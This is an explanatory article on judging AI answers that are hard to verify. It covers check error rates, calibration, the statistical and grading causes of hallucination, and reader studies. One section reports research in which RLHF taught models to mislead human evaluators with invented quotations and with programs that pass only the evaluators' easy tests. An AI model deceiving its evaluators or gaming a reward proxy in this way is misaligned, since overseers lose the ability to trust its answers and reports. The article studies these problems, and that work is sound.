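# How to get reliable answers from an AI model to questions no one can easily check, and how to tell expert-sounding answers from correct ones

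## What a check can tell you when the answer is unknown

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people increasingly use them to look things up. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* summarises a study of millions of conversations in which information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use. Readers can confirm many of the answers in a minute, but they usually can't confirm a solution to a research problem, a specialist judgment or a forecast. They then have to decide whether to believe the model on indirect evidence, such as how sure it sounds or whether a second model gives the same answer.

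Developers make these models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from public websites, while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts each next word slightly better. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model further to produce answers with a high predicted rating. Anthropic describes the same two stages in the documentation for its model Claude Opus 5, and paid crowd workers contribute to that model through "preference selection". In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often test the result, developers also reward correct results directly.

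### Who is unable to verify the answer

People call a question unverifiable in three different situations. In the first, only the model is unable to check the answer. If someone asks an assistant without web access where a minor nineteenth-century novelist was born, the model can rely only on what it learned in training, but the person asking can look in a reference book.

In other cases, an expert could verify the answer but the person asking cannot. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that must read hundreds of pages of records and decide, yes or no, whether a company has violated each of several laws. A lawyer with enough time could check each verdict against the records, but the manager who asked has neither the time nor the training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats tasks that are easy for a domain expert to judge,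 but not for a non-expert, as a separate category because the expert can supply the ground truth, meaning the correct answer known independently of the model under test.

Some questions have no known answer. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7 (unless the standard axioms of mathematics leave it undecided), but nobody knows which. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists it among 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. If a model answered "6" without a proof, nobody could tell whether it was right. An accepted proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every logical step, would settle the question. Forecasts and most professional judgments have no equivalent of Lean, so people rely on checks that can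 be wrong.

### What a passed check is worth

A check on a model's answer might be a second model's verdict, a search for the cited sources, or a quick look for a feature that good answers tend to have. If you apply the same check to every answer the model gives to a large batch of similar questions, three numbers determine how likely a passing answer is to be correct. The base rate, p, is the share of all answers that are correct. The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that the check passes. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

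Right answers make up a fraction p of the batch and the check passes 1 − r of them, so right answers that pass amount to p(1 − r) of the whole. Wrong answers make up 1 − p, and the check passes a fraction a of those, which adds (1 − p)a. The chance that an answer is right, given that it passed, is the first quantity divided by the total that passed:

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a)

This is Bayes' rule, which doctors use to interpret laboratory tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the more common a disease is, the more confident a doctor can be that a positive test indicates it.

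Suppose a model gets 20% of a class of hard questions right (p = 0.2). Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are right and 800 are wrong. Assume each check below rejects 5% of the right answers (r = 0.05).

| Check | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Chance that a passed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict check, a = 0.05 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| Lenient check, a = 0.40 | 190 | 320 | 37% |
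| Fluent technical prose, a = 0.90 | 190 | 720 | 21% |

Each check passes 190 of the 200 right answers, so someone who tested the checks only on answers already known to be right would find them equally good. They differ only in how many wrong answers they pass. If nine in ten wrong answers are also written in fluent technical prose, finding such prose barely raises the odds that an answer is right, no matter how many right answers have it too. Its absence is more informative, because an answer without it has an 11% chance of being right, about half the base rate.

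Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the rise over the base rate "verifier gain". The three checks have gains of 63, 17 and 1 percentage points. Verifier gain also predicts how much answers improve when a person keeps asking for new ones until one passes. Lu and colleagues tested this on 144 pairings of an answering model with a checking model, and the improvement they observed was closer to the predicted gain with up to ten attempts per question than with up to three.

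The formula is simpler in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the rule that a pass multiplies the odds by (1 − r)/a, the rate at which right answers pass divided by the rate at which wrong ones do. At a base rate of 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. The strict check multiplies them by 19, the lenient one by about 2.4 and fluent prose by 1.06. A check that passes right and wrong answers equally often has a ratio of 1 and tells you nothing about whether an answer is right. Passing two checks multiplies the odds by both ratios only if the checks' mistakes are independent, meaning that a wrong answer that passes the first is no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the second. In medicine this ratio is called the positive likelihood ratio, and *Medical Diagnostic Tests* counts a value between 5 and 10 as strong evidence and one above 10 as convincing.

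If the base rate is low enough, an answer that passes a check with a convincing ratio can still be more likely wrong than right. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of their 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none. At a base rate of 3%, passing the strict check in the table would raise the probability that an answer is correct to only 37%. Lean avoids this problem because its false acceptance rate is practically zero.

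Base rates also differ between systems on the same questions, so a rate measured on one system can be badly wrong for another. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a set of open problems on which GPT-6 Astra, with two hours for each, produced no solution that passed both an automatic checker and a model judge (a language model that decides whether an answer is correct). OpenAI then tried its internal models and returned proposed solutions to 21 of the problems. The benchmark's creators consider 10 of these solutions genuine.

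Citation checking shows the same effect. The base rate here is the share of references that are fabricated. When that share is 2%, a realistic figure for papers at an academic venue, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent verifier in *HALLMARK* (2026) point to a real fabrication. These figures imply that a flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by about nine, which would count as strong evidence in medical diagnosis. If half the references were fabricated and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, about 90% of its flags would be correct.

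### Error rates of real checks

The false acceptance rates of model judges can be closer to the lenient row of the table than to the strict one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports how eight model judges treated answers that Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, gave to problems from the mathematics test MATH-500. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.8. At a base rate of 20%, a pass from such a judge raises the chance of being right to about 31%. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts raised acceptance to 95.5% of correct answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, which makes the ratio slightly worse. The judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, with a third of the 11,015 accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, repeating the check did help, cutting acceptance of wrong answers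 by a quarter while acceptance of correct ones rose. A false acceptance rate therefore depends on both the check and the type of question, so a figure from one subject may mislead in another.

Other checks err in the opposite direction, rejecting many correct answers. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models each wrote small programs to test whether an AI agent had completed a task properly. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model that wrote them, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. Failing such a check is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. If 20% of answers are correct, and a check accepts 10% of the wrong ones and rejects 60% of the correct ones, a pass raises the probability that an answer is correct to 50%, but a failure lowers it only to 14%. In this example, discarding every rejected answer would lose more correct answers than it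 keeps.

A large trial gives figures for these quantities on real open problems. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's built-in verifier marked 212 responses as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could grade 200 of these definitively, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63, or 31.5%, technically correct. But 50 of the 63 solved a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Only 13 of the 200, or 6.5%, solved the intended problem, and eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature.

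The trial does not reveal the base rate or the false rejection rate, because nobody graded the other 488 cases, but it does show that the false acceptance rate was at least 22%. If all 488 were wrong answers that the verifier rejected, it passed 137 of 625 wrong answers, and any right answers among the 488 would make the rate higher. Feng and colleagues add that formal proof does not fix a misread question, since a proof checker confirms only the statement it is given. Adamczewski and Bloom address this by having Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, review by hand each statement that a machine had translated into Lean. For questions without a proof checker, researchers estimate p, a and r on stand-in questions whose answers they already know.

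### Confidence as a check

Many of the signs people use to judge an answer are scores rather than a pass or fail. For example, a model's stated confidence may be 70%, or seven of its ten attempts may give the same answer. Such a score can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

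The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the probability stated for each answer and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a lower score is better. The table shows three imaginary models that give the same five answers, two of which are right, with different levels of confidence.

| | Correct? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
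| Answer 1 | Yes | 40% | 95% | 67% |
| Answer 2 | Yes | 40% | 95% | 67% |
| Answer 3 | No | 40% | 90% | 67% |
| Answer 4 | No | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| Answer 5 | No | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, since two answers in five are right and it puts 40% on each. It is also useless for deciding which two to believe. Model B is wildly overconfident, averaging 92% where 40% would be correct, yet a reader who accepted only its answers at 95% would be right every time. Model C is calibrated and moderately good at sorting: two of its three answers at 67% are right, and so are none of its answers at 0%. (Five answers keep the sums short. A real test of calibration needs hundreds.)

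Any cutoff on a confidence scale turns it into a check with a false acceptance rate (a) and a false rejection rate (r). For Model B, a cutoff at 95% makes both rates 0. For Model A, every cutoff accepts all the answers or none of them, so passing the check doesn't change the odds that an answer is correct. Model B's fault is also easier to repair, because someone with enough answers of known correctness can measure how often its answers at 90% and 95% are correct and relabel them. Relabelling can't separate Model A's correct answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence.

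The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they believed. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q but announces f. The expected penalty is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which rearranges to (f − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on f, so the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster honestly announces q. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule. Brier tried his score on ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, while announcing a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice those on the scale used above. The constant forecast is Model A's strategy,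 and Brier described it as the best available to a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another.

Real language models can come close to it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three confidence signals on 842 factual and mathematical questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. The signals were the confidence that the models stated in words, converted to probabilities; agreement among ten answers to the same question; and the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The probe's results fell between those of the other two. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement (0.037 against 0.070), mostly because it stayed near the base rate. But agreement had twice the resolution, which measures how far the success rate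 at each level of confidence departs from the overall rate. Agreement also had the best Brier score, 0.147, against 0.152 for the probe and 0.171 for stated confidence. Putting 28% on every answer would have scored about 0.202. The models were small members of the Qwen2.5 family, with at most 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for the large assistants most people use.

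## Why models give confident wrong answers

If a model said "I don't know" whenever it couldn't answer correctly, readers could believe every answer it gave, even if its success rate was low. In practice, models often answer anyway. Researchers call a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact a hallucination. Hallucinations begin in pretraining. The way developers score models and their use of human approval in training can then preserve hallucinations or make them harder to spot.

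### Pretraining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to such errors even if the training text contained no mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

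The core of the proof is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Take a large set of plausible texts and divide it into valid ones (V) and errors (E), counting "I don't know" as valid. In the recognition task, half the items come from the same source as the error-free training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as "valid". Otherwise it counts as an "error". For any model,

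error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration.

Both kinds of recognition mistake lead to errors in writing. If the model gives an error a probability above 1/|E|, it wrongly recognises that error as valid. This adds 1/(2|E|) to the recognition error rate, because the errors share half the test equally. The model also writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the amount added to the recognition error rate. If the model gives some valid texts probabilities at or below 1/|E|, it wrongly rejects them. When δ is small, the model writes texts in this probability range about as often as they occur in the training text. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts in this range make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of what it writes in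 this range is errors.

The bound is informative only when both subtracted terms are small. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than valid ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so this bound is uninformative for it, though Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

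The other term, δ, is the gap between the share of training text above the 1/|E| line and the share of the model's output above it. δ depends on how often the model writes certain texts, not on the confidence it states in words. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, while a gap remains, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the texts above the line together would fit the training text better, and the training procedure searches for such improvements.

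A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. It doesn't violate the bound, because its output differs so much from ordinary text that δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucination unavoidable only in models that have just finished pretraining, since later training can in principle remove it.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they derive a figure. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In full, with a probability of at least 99%,

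error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered nowhere else in the training data, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With s = 0.2, m = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18.

Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because of a statistical estimate devised by Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements concern people whose birthdays appear only once, about a fifth of further statements would concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. The model could memorise the birthdays that appear once, but it has no clue to the missing ones, and it has learned from text that usually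 supplies a date. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the answers to unseen questions as if they were drawn at random after training. This doesn't affect the result, because training could not have depended on those answers. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses at random on others. That model errs at a rate of about s, the share of statements whose facts appear only once, so the proven minimum error rate could not be raised much.

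This result explains some errors better than others. It fits the fact that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training text. It fits less well with the books and articles that models invent, because researchers list their real publications in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models make these errors because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The result also doesn't cover research problems and forecasts, which are not arbitrary facts. The general bound still applies to them, but calculating it requires measuring how well the model separates valid answers from errors, which can't be done without the missing ground truth.

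### Scoring

After pretraining, developers could train a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. A right answer typically gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

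Deducting points for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is c, the expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)L, which is positive only when c > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 requires 3, and 0.9 requires 9. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) If a model is 60% sure of an answer and the threshold is 0.75, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With no penalty, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty in the question, as some school examiners do, so that a model can adjust how readily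 it guesses.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem by comparing two of the company's models from that year on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison and also tried telling both models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
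|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Repeat, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Repeat, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In OpenAI's comparison, the older o4-mini had higher accuracy across all questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it answered, against 24% for o4-mini. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost three, both models would have scored below zero. Someone who wanted only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right would therefore have been better off using neither model.

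In the repeat, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini when told to guess, which shows that its lower accuracy came from declining to answer. Guessing gave it about 6 more right answers per 100 questions and 56 more wrong ones. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

Right-or-wrong grading can also make a useful safeguard look harmful. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; otherwise the model abstained. The table gives the results when no penalty was stated. The final column is the share of right answers kept divided by the share of wrong answers kept, calculated from the rounded scores.

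| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 2.7 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 1.4 |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the four models but lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, including a rule with no penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard improved every model's score.

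Some later tests do deduct points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), created for the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. At the launch in November 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero on a scale from −100 to 100.

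Scores had risen a long way by late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models had mastered, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. That implies it answered about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Roughly 87% of its full answers were right. But when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

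Artificial Analysis calls that last figure the hallucination rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%. A low rate can be misleading, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third at 8%. The share of the answers a model gives that are right is more useful for deciding whether to believe one of them.

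Newer models do not always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right on the original test, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, that is about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, these changes cancel out, but with a penalty of 3, Fable 5.1 would score about 3.6 points lower per 100 questions than Fable 5. Anthropic describes a similar change in Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and wrong answers.

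### Objections to the scoring account

Test scores are not a training signal, but OpenAI argues that grading can still cause hallucinations indirectly. It proposes that developers use scores to choose data, methods and finished models, and so end up selecting for guessing. The experiments show that this incentive exists, but they do not show a developer rejecting a safeguard because of it. OpenAI's own history is mixed evidence, since the company released GPT-5-mini even though the model scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

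Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience v1.1, which penalises errors, as one of nine tests in the company's main ranking. This weakens the 2025 complaint that leaderboards rarely include such tests, although one such test among nine may not outweigh the advantage of guessing on other tests.

Another objection is that better incentives can't help a model that is unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. The four-model experiment partly supports this. As the stated penalty rose, the models abstained more, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question. OpenAI replies that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. In its example, a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, but a model that knows some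 has to work out how confident to be. Hard research questions are usually like the second case, because the model knows a good deal about the subject. Developers can train models to judge their confidence more directly by rewarding accurate statements of it.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that better models and web search won't by themselves eliminate hallucinations, because some questions will remain unanswerable and right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. They concede that their own remedy is hard to apply in practice, since people asking ordinary questions rarely say how serious a mistake would be. The harm could range from slight, for a wrong guess about an acronym, to fatal, for one about the load limit of a lift.

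### Human approval

RLHF rewards answers that people are likely to approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether this makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In the reading task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 word fragments, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

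Wen and colleagues trained two models to imitate good solutions, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, and compared each with a version that had also been through RLHF. For reading, they ran RLHF twice, once with a reward based on public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and once with a reward based on people's judgments of arguments on this task. They had too few human ratings of programs to do the same for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because their evaluators tended to check a program with two or three simple tests.

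The reading and programming tasks used 250 questions each. In the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage available. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

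| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase in false acceptance does not come from one version facing harder questions. If evaluators had accepted 90% of correct programs both before and after RLHF (an assumed figure), their approval would have multiplied the odds that a program was correct by 3.0 before and 1.9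 after. For reading with the Chatbot Arena reward, the same assumption gives 1.9 before and 1.3 after.

The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the RLHF programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the result. In a control, Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The damage therefore came from rewarding something that only resembled correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

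The evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but more convincingly after. One wrong answer included made-up quotations with precise economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which made the mistake easier to notice. In programming, one incorrect program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set, yet that version's programs often failed the evaluator's first test. A probe that could identify deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly did little better than chance at identifying the incorrect programs written after RLHF.

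These were small, older models with 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were in a hurry. The programming reward was also unusually easy to exploit. The effect may be quite different in size for a current assistant when an expert has an afternoon to check its answers. RLHF also makes models more truthful in some ways. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which a human rater has a fair chance of noticing.

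Human votes still help decide which models look best. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the March 2026 ratings on Arena, where Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI all scored between 1,481 and 1,503. Those ratings record which answers voters preferred, and voters can prefer a wrong answer for the reasons Wen and colleagues observed. Using models as judges instead does not remove the problem, because they sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as right, as Kalai and colleagues note.

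## Why wrong answers look expert, and what specialists find in them

A language model's training text contains far more examples of how specialists write than of any particular specialist fact. Thousands of mathematics papers show how to set out a proof, split it into lemmas (smaller results used as steps) and cite earlier work, but the result that a new question depends on may appear in only one paper or in none. A model can therefore write a convincing answer even when it lacks that result, and Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make answers more persuasive without making them more correct.

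Researchers have measured how ordinary readers respond to answers that look expert. Mathematicians have graded AI-written proofs line by line, which shows where the errors tend to be.

### Readers and style

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. Users rated the two equally highly, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. This doesn't prove that users ignored accuracy. They may have noticed the errors and given them no more weight than a pleasant style, or they may have noticed neither the errors nor the style. Either way, their ratings would not help anyone else decide which chatbot to believe.

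*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a related study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more users trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people are often prejudiced against machines, which they expect to lack intuition, and that a conversational manner weakens this prejudice along with some useful caution. Sundar adds that a reply to a user's exact question seems tailored to that user. The researchers think that giving users a way to verify answers may restore some of the caution.

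People who have a way to verify answers don't always use it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave people fact-checking tools alongside a chatbot and found that checking depended on the person, with some always checking and others never doing so. A warmer chatbot made people more likely to agree with its wrong answers. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though this may be because careful people are more likely to consult them.

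In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its errors. This may not conflict with the studies that found a pleasant manner harmful, because politeness, warmth and chattiness are different things. In experiments like these, the researchers decide how the chatbot talks and whether it is right, so the results show how readers respond but not whether warmer answers from ordinary assistants are wrong more often.

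A warning can help readers tell hallucinated text from genuine text. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed people genuine text and text with different degrees of hallucination. A warning lowered belief in the hallucinated text but not in the genuine text.

### Readers given wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants had access to AI advice, and all of them could leave any question blank or write "I don't know".

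The researchers wanted the model's advice to be wrong, so they asked about details too minor to appear in much online text and used Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, participants queried the model live. In the other four, they saw one of three saved answers to each question. Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but often answered the others correctly.

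In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. The last three experiments also recorded accuracy. The table gives their results for participants with no money at stake, and the final column shows the share of attempted questions that people answered correctly.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without and with AI | Correct, without and with AI | Correct among answers given |
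|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% | 34%, 10% |
| Fourth | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% | 41%, 11% |
| Fifth (advice shown automatically) | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% | 42%, 7% |

Anyone who followed the advice would almost always be wrong, so the fall in accuracy is a poor guide to the harm from an ordinary assistant. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more informative, because people were free to decline. People also gave up correct answers. If the advice had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong guesses, they would still have answered about 28% of questions correctly.

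In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, although only a tenth of the answers given with AI were correct. Participants were therefore badly overconfident after reading AI answers to these questions.

Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Those who could choose whether to see the AI's advice asked for it less often. In the fourth experiment, they asked on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. Accuracy with AI rose to between 14% and 17%. But in the fifth experiment, people with AI still answered "I don't know" to only 7% of questions, compared with 39% for people without it. At those rates, people with AI lost about 6.5 cents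 per question and people without it lost less than 1 cent, so both groups would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

The experiments show that people accept a great deal of wrong advice, but Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test advice that is usually right. We therefore don't know how much more often people accept right advice, which limits what we can conclude about how well readers tell right advice from wrong.

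### Specialists and unpublished problems

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they have found but not yet published. Experts can grade the attempts against these solutions, which no model could have read online. The project has run three batches of ten problems in 2026.

The first batch, in February, was an informal trial. The organisers posted the problems, let anyone attempt them for a week and then released the solutions. They did not grade the attempts or verify how much help the AI systems had received from people, so the batch provides no reliable success rates. It served mainly as preparation for the second batch, which *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes as a formal benchmark.

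For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help during the run. They had already tried the ten problems on several strong models, with 30 minutes for each attempt, and none had solved any. Thirty specialists refereed the systems' solutions. The editors replaced each system's name with an animal's, such as Ocelot or Badger, and sent every solution to at least two referees.

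Referees gave each solution one of four grades: "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" or "reject". A solution with a gap could still get "minor revisions" if the referee was sure that a mathematician in the field could fix it without further review. A correct, comprehensible solution got at least "minor revisions", even if it was badly written or poorly cited. The top two grades counted as a pass, so a pass reflects the mathematics rather than the presentation.

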